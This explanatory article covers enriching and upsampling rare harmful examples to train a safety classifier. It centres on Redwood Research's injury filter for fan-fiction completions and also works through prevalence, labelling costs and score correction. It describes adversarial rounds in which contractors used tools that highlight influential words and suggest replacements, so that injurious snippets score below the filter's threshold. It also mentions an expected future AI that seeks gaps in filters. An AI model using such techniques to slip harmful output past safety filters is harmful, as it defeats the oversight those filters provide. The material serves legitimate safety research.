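# Injury-enriched training data: oversampling rare harmful text to train a classifier

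## Why random samples contain too few harmful examples

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes. Developers usually train one by collecting texts, having people label each with its class, and adjusting the program until its output matches the labels. A classifier can serve as a safety filter that blocks any text it labels harmful before readers see it. But most sources contain little harmful text, so a random sample gives the classifier few harmful examples to learn from. One remedy is enrichment, in which developers use simple rules to pick out texts that are likely to be harmful, then have people label those.

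*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a fiction filter built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model adds one sentence (the completion) to three sentences of a story (the prompt). A classifier evaluates the two together, as a snippet, and has to reject any completion in which a character gets hurt. Labellers found an injury in only 2,447 (about 2.4%) of 100,033 snippets that had not been preselected.

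### Prevalence, errors and scores

That 2.4% is the prevalence, or base rate, of the target class, which is the kind of text the classifier must find. Prevalence is the share of texts in a given distribution that belong to the target class. Here, the 2.4% is for the natural distribution, meaning texts as the generator produces them, before any selection. Prevalence depends on the distribution, and would presumably be higher among war stories alone.

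The classifier gives each snippet a score, usually a number between 0 and 1, and rejects the snippet if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 snippets are injurious, a prevalence of 1%, and a classifier sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Rejected | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injurious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
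| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of injurious snippets that the classifier lets through, 20 out of 100, or 20%. Recall is one minus that, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless snippets that the classifier rejects, 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of rejected snippets that are injurious, 80 out of 575, or 14%. Precision is low here because it depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier. Lowering the threshold never lowers recall, but it rejects more harmless text. Researchers who want a single number often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.24 here and would be 1 for a perfect classifier.

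Accuracy, the share of all snippets that the classifier sorts correctly, is misleading when harmful examples are rare. This filter gets 9,485 of 10,000 right, or about 95%. A filter that never rejects anything gets 9,900 right, or 99%, but stops no injuries. Silcock and Löwe (2026) point out in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* that a classifier that always answers "no" has an accuracy of one minus the prevalence, so its score rises as the target class gets rarer. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, give a more extreme example, in which one item in 10,000 is positive and a classifier can reach 99.99% accuracy even though half of what it flags is wrong.

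### The cost of finding positives at random

Positives are texts in the target class, and negatives are all other texts. If the prevalence of positives is p, people who label n randomly drawn texts will find np positives on average. To find k positives, they need to label about k/p texts.

| Prevalence | Average number of positives in 1,000 labels | Range covering at least 95% of samples | Labels needed for 1,000 positives |
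|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 82 to 119 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 to 17 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0 to 3 | 1,000,000 |

The third column follows from the binomial distribution, in which the number of positives among n random texts at prevalence p has a standard deviation of √(np(1−p)). For 1,000 texts at 10% prevalence, that is about 9.5 around an average of 100, so a team can count on getting close to 100 positives. At 1%, it is about 3 around an average of 10, and one team may find four times as many positives as another that labeled the same number of texts. At 0.1%, a team has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of finding none in 1,000 texts. To be 95% sure of finding at least one, it has to label about 3/p texts, or 3,000 at this prevalence.

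Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, observed that if one text in 1,000 belongs to the class, a rate they called "not atypical", and the budget covers only 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no examples of the class.

Later measurements support them. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 20,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022 for each of eight languages and four countries, and had three people label every tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The share was 1.7% in India and 0.2% in Kenya, so the Kenyan sample took 60,000 judgements to yield about 40 hateful tweets. Harmful examples can be even rarer in chatbot traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible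 signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, finding 1,000 positives would require labeling about 2 million random messages for the first category and 10 million for the second. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, because small differences in method can greatly affect the results when events are this rare.

Prevalence also depends on what one counts. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is three times the share of messages, even though the criterion for messages is looser. Estimates of malicious use of AI services vary far more. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) cites estimates that bots and fraud farms produce between 37% and 73% of web traffic, but assumes that as few as 0.01% of transactions are malicious on a platform that checks its customers' identity and payment.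 It concludes that collecting 1,000 malicious examples there would take 10 million transactions. The 0.01% is a deliberately cautious assumption, not a measurement, but it shows that prevalence in one distribution is a poor guide to prevalence in another.

These calculations assume that the labels are correct. Varadarajan, Juhng and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer and Active Learning for Dissonance Detection*, note that labellers easily miss rare instances. Marking harmless texts as harmful also does damage. If a labeller makes this mistake on one harmless text in 200, then 1,000 texts at a prevalence of 0.1% yield one real positive and five false ones.

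### Why ten positives are not enough

Suppose a team labels 1,000 random snippets and finds that ten of them, or 1%, describe injuries. Training a classifier on this sample causes two problems.

Ten positive examples cover very little of the target class. People in stories get stabbed, fall down stairs, drown, catch fevers and burn their hands on stoves. If a type of injury makes up 5% of all injurious completions, the chance that ten random positives include no example of it is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. With 100 positives, the chance falls to 0.6%. A classifier may still recognise a drowning from what the underlying language model already encodes about water and lungs, but the labels don't guarantee it. With only ten positives, accidental features such as a character's name or a turn of phrase can also separate them from the negatives just as well as injury does.

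Learning to recognize the positives also reduces the training loss only slightly. Training lowers the average loss, a penalty for scores that disagree with the labels. If 1% of texts are positive, a classifier that gives every text a score of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 under the usual logarithmic loss, while one that gives every text a score of 0.01 has an average loss of 0.056. The classifier can therefore eliminate more than nine tenths of the loss without learning to distinguish texts that describe injuries from those that don't.

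Varadarajan and colleagues ran into this failure when they tried to detect cognitive dissonance in tweets, that is, pairs of statements in which a person's own beliefs or actions clash. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 901 random examples, 43 of them positive. Precision, recall and F1 for the dissonance class were all zero. A classifier that never reports dissonance would still have had an accuracy of about 95%. A version trained on disagreements in an online debate forum got a poor F1 of 0.32 on the same test texts, which shows that the model could detect some dissonance.

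Somewhat more than ten positives can be enough for an easy class. Silcock and Löwe trained a smaller relative of RoBERTa on 50 positives and 50 negatives, then added 1,000 random texts, which contributed about ten more positives at a prevalence near 1%. Over 25 runs, F1 averaged 0.52 for picking out world news among other news, but only 0.13 for finding hate speech against religious groups. The small number of positives alone does not explain the lower score, because a loosely defined class is hard to learn from about 1,100 labels, and none of the study's more sophisticated selection methods scored above 0.19 on it.

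The lopsided ratio of negatives to positives contributes to the problem, but so does the small number of positives. Silcock and Löwe had weighted the loss so that each class counted equally, and the hate speech classifier still failed. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) reports that even a very high imbalance does little harm if the classes are well separated and the training set represents both sufficiently. A random sample of one million snippets at 1% prevalence has the same ratio as a sample of 1,000, but it contains 10,000 injuries instead of ten. Varadarajan and colleagues call it "absolute rarity" when positives are few in number as well as in proportion.

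So for a team with a fixed budget, the choice of texts to label can matter more than the number. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) is a study of decision trees, which classify examples by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. On one of its datasets, a training set with 80% rare-class examples outperformed a set twice as large with 40% or fewer, and a set four times as large with 10% or fewer. This is one dataset, and decision trees are very different from language models reading fiction, so the result shows only that a smaller set with a larger share of rare examples can work better.

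### Enrichment and upsampling

People use "oversampling" for two responses to the shortage of positives: enrichment, which selects text before labelling to find new positives, and upsampling, which repeats labelled positives during training. Redwood's team did both. It selected stories that were likely to involve injury, which brought the injurious share of its initial training set to 10%, and then repeated injurious snippets up to five times during training.

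Upsampling requires no new labels. Including each of ten positives five times alongside 990 negatives raises the positive share from 1% to 4.8%, and has nearly the same effect as counting every error on a positive five times. It can therefore reduce the imbalance in the loss, but it doesn't improve coverage, because a type of injury missing from the original ten positives, such as drowning, is still missing after they are repeated.

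Enrichment relies on a heuristic, a hand-written rule that predicts the target class imperfectly, such as a combination of keywords. Suppose a rule selects 20% of injurious snippets and 1.8% of harmless ones. Applied to 500,000 snippets at 1% prevalence, it selects 1,000 of the 5,000 injurious ones and 8,910 of the 495,000 harmless ones, so about one selected snippet in ten is injurious. Finding 1,000 injurious snippets therefore takes roughly 9,900 labels, instead of the 100,000 needed with random sampling. Running the rule over half a million texts adds almost no work.

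The gain shrinks as the class gets rarer. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only about one in 90 of the snippets selected by the same rule is injurious, because the rule still selects almost as many harmless snippets by mistake. *Text Grafting* (2024) reports the same pattern in an experiment on news articles. The precision of an automatic method for mining texts on a topic dropped sharply as the researchers made that topic rarer.

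A worse problem is that the 4,000 injurious snippets the rule missed may differ in kind from the thousand it found. If the keywords are all about weapons, for example, the thousand positives may contain no drownings. Silcock and Löwe describe a similar bias in news coverage of contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to search for, and articles that use the seemingly precise phrase "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives. They also point out that a team cannot correct such a bias directly, because if it knew which part of the class was missing, it could just search for it.

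### Other sources of positives, and the evidence on enrichment

Enrichment has alternatives, and teams often combine them. In active learning, a classifier trained on the labels so far helps choose which texts people label next. Lewis and Gale proposed an early version, uncertainty sampling, which picks the texts whose predicted class is least certain. People can also write positive examples by hand, as Redwood's contractors did when they wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. A language model can generate positive examples from a description of the class or by paraphrasing existing examples.

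Evidence on how well enrichment works comes from several kinds of sources. Redwood's project documents one team's choices in detail, but a single project can't show what a different selection would have produced. Researchers can use statistical theory to predict how selection and repetition distort a classifier's scores, but real keyword rules may break the theory's assumptions. Controlled experiments are better at isolating cause because researchers can hold the labelling budget fixed and change only the class proportions or the method of choosing texts. Audits of datasets that other people collected by keyword show what the keywords missed. Accounts of deployed filters describe what developers do under commercial pressure, but seldom include a comparison. Measuring how many harmful texts a finished filter lets through in use requires testing it on text that no rule has selected, where harmful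 examples are again scarce.

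## How Redwood Research built its injury-enriched training set

Redwood's team began the project in August 2021. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, described the plan in a post for Redwood Research that September, and the team published a retrospective in September 2022. A language model called the generator writes completions until the classifier accepts one. The final system stopped after 100 attempts. The classifier in the final experiments was DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model with 304 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

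### The task and its target

Ziegler and colleagues call their choice to ban injuries arbitrary. They wanted a task that non-experts could judge and a small model could learn, so that they could study failure rates far lower than machine learning researchers usually aim for. An injury stood in for a catastrophe, meaning something a future AI system must not do even once. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an August 2022 podcast interview by Filan, Ziegler, the paper's first author, contrasted the project with academic work on resisting deliberate attacks. He said that such work may report success rates of around 50%, whereas his team wanted "as many nines as we can", as in 99.9% or 99.99%, at least on ordinary stories.

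This target makes rare kinds of injury important. Without a filter, 2.4% of the generator's completions contain an injury. Suppose the team wants at most one in 10,000. If the classifier catches every stabbing and shooting but misses one kind of injury that makes up 1% of all injuries, about 2.4 in 10,000 completions will still contain one. The training set therefore needs many injuries of many kinds. Rejecting harmless text is a less serious mistake because the generator can produce another completion, so the team could reject a lot of it as long as readers did not find the accepted completions worse.

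Under the labellers' definition, a snippet is injurious if, on the most natural reading, its completion introduces a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveals that an injury in the prompt was worse than the prompt suggested. The injury must have started by the end of the completion and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death count. According to Shlegeris's post for Redwood Research, damage to skeletons and robots does not count, and labellers had to ask how to treat vampires and the Terminator.

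Under this definition, an injury in the prompt does not make a snippet injurious. In one example from Ziegler and colleagues, a boy accidentally cuts himself in the prompt and says in the completion that it doesn't hurt. The labellers judged the snippet harmless, but all four of the project's final classifiers rejected it.

### From an archive of stories to snippets

The stories came from a 300 GB archive of fanfiction.net, a site where amateurs publish stories about existing characters. Ziegler and colleagues define what they call the "random distribution" of snippets by a procedure with four steps:

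1. Remove most of the authors' notes and other text around the stories, using signals such as "a/n" and "END".
2. Draw a random passage of four sentences, no longer than 1,200 characters. The first three form the prompt.
3. Discard the passage if a language detector does not recognise it as English, if the prompt has fewer than eight letters, or if the text contains corrupt characters.
4. Replace the fourth sentence with a new one from the generator. The generator writes 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the program cuts the text at the first full stop after the 16th character, or adds a full stop if there is none.

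The program identified sentences only by their full stops, so some prompts contain an exchange of shouts and questions in addition to the three sentences it counted.

Because of the fourth step, a person wrote each prompt and a language model generated each completion. The model was GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is openly available and which the team trained further on fan fiction. The 2.4% prevalence is therefore how often this model introduces injuries when it continues random passages, and fan fiction writers may do so more or less often.

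### The keyword rules and the replaced completion

Only 2.4% of random snippets contain an injury, so labellers have to read about 41 to find one. For the initial training set, the team wrote rules by hand to find injuries faster. In one rule that Ziegler and colleagues describe, the word "sliced" was a strong sign of injury if the snippet also contained a word for a weapon, such as "sword", and no word related to food, such as "bread". The food condition removes kitchen scenes, which would otherwise waste labels. The team selected snippets whose original completions matched the rules, replaced those completions with sentences from the generator, and sent the results to the labellers.

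The rules select passages before the generator writes the sentence that labellers judge, so the rules can raise the share of injuries only because some prompts lead to injury more often than others. Suppose a prompt ends with a knight raising his sword, and the author's next sentence is "He sliced the guard's arm." The rule selects the passage. The generator then writes a new fourth sentence for labellers to judge, in which the guard may bleed, run away or start to negotiate.

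Let q(x) be the probability that the generator continues prompt x with an injury. In a random sample, the expected share of positives is the average of q(x) over all prompts, which is 2.4% here. In a selected sample, it is the average over the selected prompts. The share of original completions that describe injuries is not part of either calculation. As an invented example, if 80% of the selected passages' original completions describe injuries but the generator produces an injury after only 12% of the same prompts, the labelled set will be 12% positive.

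This probably helps explain why enrichment raised the injurious share of the training set to only 10%. The explanation is an inference from the procedure, and Ziegler and colleagues report no test of it. In principle, they could easily have tested it by having labellers judge the original completions of a few hundred selected passages alongside the generated ones.

Another possible explanation is that the team mixed the selected passages with random ones, which would have diluted the injuries. In its May 2022 report on the project, Redwood Research describes the data as "mildly injury-enriched (but otherwise mostly random)", which may refer to such a mix. For example, if the rules supplied a quarter of the set and the rest had the natural prevalence of 2.4%, about 33% of the selected passages must have been injurious to give 10% overall. The report does not give the proportions, and both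 explanations may be true.

Shlegeris's post for Redwood Research says that "less than 1%" of random fan fiction excerpts are at all likely to be continued in an injurious way. This is consistent with the 2.4% figure because he was counting prompts with a high q(x), whereas 2.4% is the average of q(x) over all prompts, most of which carry a low risk. For example, if 1% of prompts led to an injury half the time and the other 99% did so 1.9% of the time, the average would be 2.4%, and about four fifths of all injuries would follow prompts that showed no particular sign of danger. These numbers are also invented, but if the real distribution is similar, rules that rely on the prompt will mostly find injuries in dangerous scenes and leave out those that happen unexpectedly.

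Prompts seem to differ a lot in how often their completions are rejected. At the thresholds that Ziegler and colleagues chose, their classifiers rejected about 30% of random snippets, but 50% to 60% of the completions that the generator proposed while the filter was running. If rejection were equally likely after every prompt, the two figures would match. They differ because the generator has to retry many times on some prompts, so these prompts account for many of the proposals. Most rejected snippets are harmless, so the gap is direct evidence only that the classifiers' scores vary by prompt, but it still suggests that selecting prompts is a reasonable way to find injuries.

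Replacing the original completions also meant that the classifier trained on the generator's sentences, which the finished version would have to classify. It removed a shortcut as well. Had the team kept the original sentences, every injury found by the example rule would have had the word "sliced" in or near its completion, and the classifier could have learned to detect the word instead of the injury. With new completions, similar fight scenes end in injury in some snippets and not in others, so the classifier has to learn to distinguish them.

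It doesn't remove the bias towards certain scenes. A rule about weapons selects fight scenes, and a generator that continues a fight is more likely to write a wound than a fever. Other rules may have covered illness, drowning and accidents, but Ziegler and colleagues give only this one example, so readers can't tell which kinds of injury the rules selected most often.

### Labelling

More than 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Most labellers were contractors found through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Surge, a data-labelling company. Redwood's staff also labelled some snippets. To check that labellers understood the task, the team had them label ten snippets whose correct answers the staff had already chosen, and it later audited a sample of their work. Labellers did not know where a snippet came from, so they could not expect an injury on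 the grounds that a rule had selected the text.

Labellers answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for each snippet. Ziegler and colleagues collected one label for 89% of the training snippets and at least two for the rest. When labellers disagreed, the researchers used a staff member's answer if there was one, and otherwise the most common answer. They broke ties by choosing the answer that more strongly indicated injury.

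Two people labelled every snippet in the unselected test set, and a third decided when they disagreed. They disagreed on 391 of 100,033 snippets, a number equal to 16% of the injuries in the set. Enrichment makes rare labelling mistakes less damaging. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks 0.2% of harmless snippets as injurious, which is about the rate implied by 391 disagreements among 200,000 labels. A random sample the size of Redwood's training set would then contain about 320 false positives and roughly 4,100 real injuries, while the enriched set would contain about 300 false positives and 16,600 real injuries. The real gain was probably smaller, because fight scenes that end without a clear injury are harder to judge than random text.

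The team treated "Unsure" labels as injurious in training to make the classifier cautious. The test set had no such option, because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, so labellers had to decide borderline cases. The team therefore tested the classifier against a somewhat different boundary from the one it had learned. Ziegler told Filan that the definition of injury had been too broad. He would have preferred a narrow definition of real failure and a wider one for training, as a safety margin.

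### What the enrichment saved

The table gives the number of labelled snippets from each source and the share that labellers marked as injurious. The team used the validation sets to compare versions of a classifier during development. The last three rows come from later rounds, in which people tried to fool the classifier.

| Source | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial stories, enriched | 166,210 (10%) | 102,297 (5%) | none |
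| Unselected stories | none | none | 100,033 (2.4%) |
| Examples written by hand | 1,492 (46%) | 253 (47%) | none |
| Automatic paraphrases | 12,514 (21%) | 1,734 (23%) | none |
| Rewrites with software tools | 4,904 (62%) | 1,513 (67%) | 1,584 (84%) |

Ten per cent of the 166,210 labelled snippets, or about 16,600, contained injuries. Finding that many by labelling random snippets would have taken about 680,000 labels at the natural prevalence (16,600 divided by 0.0245), so the rules reduced the labelling by a factor of four.

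Redwood Research's May 2022 report estimates that labelling 30,000 snippets would cost about $10,000, or 33 cents each. At that price, the training set cost about $55,000, and finding as many injuries by random sampling would have cost about $227,000. That is about $3.30 per injury found with enrichment and about $13.60 without it. These figures leave out the time that the researchers spent writing and testing rules, and they assume one label per snippet.

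The 680,000 random snippets would also have included about 660,000 harmless ones, instead of 150,000, and injuries from every kind of scene in their natural proportions. Selecting snippets by rules reduced the number of labels needed to find 16,600 injuries, but a classifier may learn less from those injuries than from 16,600 found by random sampling.

Ziegler and colleagues do not explain why the validation set has only half the training set's share of injuries, but they mention that early in the project they sampled snippets in more ad hoc ways, without applying the same constraints each time. The composition of the validation data mattered because the team trained 25 versions of each final classifier, with different random seeds and learning rates, and kept the one with the lowest false negative rate on a mixture of ordinary stories and adversarial examples.

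### Repeating the injuries

Even after enrichment, only 10% of the snippets were injurious, so the team also upsampled them, including each one up to five times in training. Five copies of each of the 16,621 injurious snippets would make 83,105 examples. Adding the 149,589 harmless snippets gives 232,694 examples, of which 36% are positive. That is the highest share this upsampling could have produced, if the 10% counts every snippet that the team treated as positive.

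That condition may not hold, because Ziegler and colleagues also write that each final classifier trained on nearly equal numbers of injurious and harmless examples, which five copies can't produce from a starting share of 10%. The "Unsure" labels may explain the difference, if the 10% counts only definite injuries and the team also copied the uncertain snippets. Five copies produce an exact balance from a starting share of one in six (16.7%), so about 7% of the snippets would have to be "Unsure", but the paper does not report that share.

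Whatever the exact mixture, injuries were many times more common in the classifier's training data than in the text it would score in use, which tends to push its scores up. In a September 2021 post for Redwood Research, Shlegeris called the then-current version "extremely uncalibrated". A snippet that scored 10% was much less than 10% likely to be injurious.

### Injuries that the rules did not supply

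By 20 September 2021, the team had a classifier trained mainly on the enriched data, and Shlegeris listed some of its worst mistakes. In one, a narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the completion reads "It had the effect that you'd expect." In another, a mother drops her baby while running. The classifier accepted both. A rule about weapons might well have selected the first prompt, but its completion only implies the injury, and the second example mentions no weapon or wound.

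More rules of the same sort might not have helped. Shlegeris argued in the same Redwood Research post that there is "no free lunch" in finding a classifier's mistakes. If a method can identify texts the classifier is likely to get wrong, the team could use it in the deployed filter and improve the filter directly. Labeling snippets the classifier only just accepts is an exception, since errors are most frequent there. He added that methods too slow to deploy can still be worth using for training. The argument suggests that keyword rules are most useful at the start, because a rule about swords and slicing adds little once a classifier has learned from 16,600 injuries.

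The team instead turned to adversarial training, in which people or programs look for texts that the classifier gets wrong and add them to the training set. It used three methods in turn. (It also had people label texts on which several classifiers disagreed, but left this out of the paper.)

In the first round, contractors wrote prompts and completions from scratch on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it was injurious. Other labellers then judged the submissions and marked only 46% of the 1,492 training examples as injurious. Ziegler and colleagues let the contractors write sentences that the generator was unlikely to produce, partly to save time and partly because they expect that a future AI system might deliberately look for gaps in a filter.

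In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples, changing names and details but keeping the key events. The team discarded every paraphrase that the classifier already rejected, and kept going until it had five to ten accepted ones for each original. This produced 12,514 training examples cheaply, but only 21% were injurious, probably because the filtering favoured paraphrases that no longer contained an injury, which the classifier correctly accepted.

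For the last round, the team gave contractors software tools to help them edit injurious snippets until the classifier's score fell below 0.05, while keeping the injury. The tools highlighted the words that affected the score most, and clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much they would lower the score. Of the 4,904 resulting training examples, 62% were injurious. Each example took a contractor about 13 minutes at first, which cost about $8 according to Redwood Research's May 2022 report. That was more than the cost of finding an injury in the enriched set but less than in random text, and the classifier had not yet learned to catch the injuries in the edited snippets. After the team retrained the classifier partway through the round, the time rose to 22 minutes.

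It is less clear how much the tools helped. Ziegler and colleagues informally tested one contractor, who succeeded once every 20 minutes with the replacement list and once in three and a half hours without it. Redwood Research reported in its retrospective that later experiments found only a twofold gain in speed.

The three rounds added about 6,400 injuries, many with none of the words a keyword rule depends on. In one, a character has agreed to send a text message about the weather if he wounds his enemy, and the completion is a message predicting snow. In another, two characters are practising with swords, and one looks down as the cloth of his trouser leg darkens from the inside. A rule about weapons could select the second scene, but the generator would be very unlikely to then write a sentence like that. People could produce such examples because they could target a particular gap,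 whereas the rules could only choose a prompt and leave the rest to the generator.

### The team's own verdict

The project fell well short of its aim. In the September 2022 retrospective, Redwood Research wrote that the classifier still failed on some randomly sampled snippets, that adversarial training had not lowered this random failure rate, and that egregious failures remained. After the paper was published, a team member took about 40 minutes with the rewriting tools to write a completion in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, before the sentence runs on into a list of patrol boats and night-time spying. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below even the strict thresholds of about 0.2% used in the final tests. The team also said the tone of its May report had been too positive.

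The classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples. With the threshold at 0.5, it classed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set as harmless, although labellers had marked 79% of the corresponding training examples as positive. (The paper gives 62% for the same training set, but the higher figure probably includes examples labelled "Unsure".) Ziegler and colleagues nonetheless report very low false negative rates on validation examples from the sources on which a classifier had trained. Both results can be true because the filter rejected examples that scored above 0.002. Training apparently raised the scores of these examples above that threshold but left nearly all of them below 0.5.

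The retrospective gives several reasons. The models were small, and about 6,000 adversarial examples were few to learn from. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they tended to write borderline cases, which left the classifier with few examples of the blatant injuries that the team most wanted to stop. Contractors also reused simple tactics that worked, and the team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tools. The team suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the rewrites. Keyword rules carry a similar risk, since any method of finding positives can give them a shared feature that a classifier may learn in place of the target class.

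### The missing comparison

None of this shows how much the enrichment contributed. The team never trained the obvious comparison, a classifier trained on 166,210 random snippets, including about 4,100 with injuries, and tested on the same unselected text. Every classifier in the paper started from the enriched stories, and the experiments varied only the adversarial data. In its retrospective, Redwood Research says that if the system had succeeded, the team could have removed components one at a time to find out which were important.

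To keep the training sets equal in size, Ziegler and colleagues removed one initial snippet for every adversarial one they added, 18,910 in all, or 11% of the enriched set. Performance on unselected text did not measurably change. The removed snippets were probably not essential for classifying ordinary stories, but the evidence is weak. The adversarial examples may have made up for their loss, and a larger difference could have been hard to detect because the classifier trained on the enriched stories alone missed only two of the 2,447 injuries in the test set.

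The team trained the generator on a small part of the archive, taking the files in alphabetical order, so its training data included a great deal of fan fiction about Alex Rider, the teenage spy of a series of novels. Shlegeris reported in his Redwood Research post that if a character was asked his name, the generator answered "Alex" about 70% of the time. Ziegler told Filan that the team noticed the mistake but kept the generator because all the data already collected depended on it. He acknowledged that the test might therefore cover a narrow range of injuries. The prompts came from the whole archive, but the injuries that labellers found were the ones this generator tended to write. It also wrote the completions in the test set, so a good test result is little evidence of how well the classifier handles kinds of injury that the generator seldom produces.

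## What selection and upsampling do to a classifier's scores

In theory, only the repetition of injurious snippets, and not the keyword rules, should have inflated the scores that Shlegeris reported, because selecting text by keyword does not change the correct score for any text. Keyword selection can, however, leave a classifier with no information about whole kinds of injury, which is harder to fix than an inflated score.

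### How selection changes the odds

A classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss learns to score each text close to the share of positives among similar texts in its training data. The effect of selection is easiest to follow in odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1−p), so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25, or one positive for every four negatives.

Take a group of similar texts, such as fight scenes. Suppose that N of them occur naturally and a share p of these are injurious. Let a be the average number of copies of each injurious one that reach the training set, and b the same number for each harmless one. Values below 1 describe selection and values above 1 describe repetition. The training set then holds apN injurious texts and b(1−p)N harmless ones, so:

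odds in the training set = (a/b) × natural odds

A keyword rule selects a text by its wording, not its label. If the rule is equally likely to pick an injurious and a harmless member of the group, a equals b and the odds stay the same. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of texts changes but the chance that a given text is positive does not. Selection by a model's scores works the same way, because although earlier labels shaped the model, a text's own label plays no part in whether it is selected.

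Upsampling does depend on the label. If a team includes five copies of every injurious snippet, a is five times b, and the odds rise fivefold in every group. This is prior shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of texts within each class stays the same.

Redwood's keyword step fits covariate shift unusually well. The generator used only the prompt to replace the author's sentence, so among snippets with the same prompt, the chance of selection could not depend on whether the new sentence described an injury.

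Researchers in some other fields can select by label. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) uses the example of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. It recommends collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which can save about 99% of the variable cost of gathering further facts about each pair. This works because historians already know which pairs were at war. A team building a text filter doesn't know the labels until it has paid for them, so it has to first select text with something like keywords.

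### Correcting for upsampling

Bayes' rule in odds form separates what upsampling changes from what it leaves alone:

P(injurious | text) / P(harmless | text) = [P(text | injurious) / P(text | harmless)] × [P(injurious) / P(harmless)]

The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the text is among injurious texts than among harmless ones. The last bracket is the prior odds, which depend only on the class proportions. Repeating every injurious snippet k times multiplies the prior odds by k and doesn't affect the likelihood ratio. Dividing the odds by k corrects for this and turns a score s into s / (s + k(1−s)).

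Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a general version of this for two classes, assuming the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the equivalent formula for any number of classes. King and Zeng explain that in logistic regression the correction changes only the constant term. Neural classifiers usually end in a logistic step too, so for a factor of five a developer can subtract ln 5, about 1.61, from that step's input.

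Suppose that labellers find 100 injurious snippets among 1,000 that a keyword rule selected, the same 10% rate as in Redwood's training set. Including each of the 100 five times gives 500 positives and 900 negatives, so about 36% of the training examples are positive. A score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1. Dividing by five to correct for the repetition gives odds of 0.2, or a probability of about 17%.

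| Classifier's score | Odds divided by 5 (correct) | Corrected from 36% to 2.4% (naive) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.04% | 0.009% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 81% |

A real chance of 2.2% for a score of 0.1 is consistent with Shlegeris's description, although the team may have used a different factor at the time.

The last column shows the result of overcorrecting. Positives made up 36% of the training examples but only 2.4% of natural snippets. A developer who knows both figures might easily correct for the whole gap as if repetition had caused all of it. That would divide the odds by about 23 instead of five. The extra factor of about 4.5 comes from treating the keyword step as prior shift.

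### Why the keyword step needs no correction

In an invented example, fight scenes make up 5% of natural snippets and contain an injury 30% of the time, while all other scenes contain one 1% of the time. The natural prevalence of injuries is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1%, or 2.45%. A rule that picks out fight scenes, regardless of how they end, raises their share of the labelled set to 31%. The share of snippets with an injury rises to 10% because the set has more fight scenes, but a fight scene is still 30% likely to contain an injury.

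In Bayes' rule, the prior odds rise from 0.025 to 0.11, and the likelihood ratio of a fight scene falls from 17 to 3.9 because fights are now common among the harmless labelled snippets too. These two changes cancel, but the naive correction reverses only the change in the prior odds. It therefore gives fight scenes a 9% chance of injury instead of 30%, and other scenes 0.2% instead of 1%. On natural text its scores average about 0.7%, less than a third of the true prevalence.

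Saerens and colleagues designed a more sophisticated, iterative procedure for cases where the new prevalence is unknown, but applying it here repeats the same mistake. The procedure starts from the training prevalence, corrects the scores of a large unlabelled sample, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate settles. In the fight-scene example, the average after the first step is 2.45%, which is exactly right. The procedure then treats the drop from 10% as prior shift and corrects for it, so the estimate falls to 0.66%, then to 0.18%, and continues towards zero. Fights make up 24% of the harmless labelled snippets but only 5% of natural text. If prior shift were the only change, the best explanation for this difference would be that natural text contains no injuries.

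Saerens and colleagues assume that class alone determines which examples enter the training set, and this example breaks that assumption. Their experiments satisfied it by design. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of two classes and tested them on data in which one class made up 20%. Correcting the scores with the true proportions raised accuracy from 67% to 78% on a diabetes dataset and from 68% to 79% on a liver disorders dataset, but only from 91% to 93% on breast cancer, where the uncorrected network already did well. The correction also improved the accuracy of poor classifiers. On artificial data, it still helped when cutting the training set from 1,000 examples to 100 raised the average error of the scores from about 0.1 to 0.2. An imprecise classifier therefore seems to be less of a problem for this method than a wrong assumption about how the examples were chosen.

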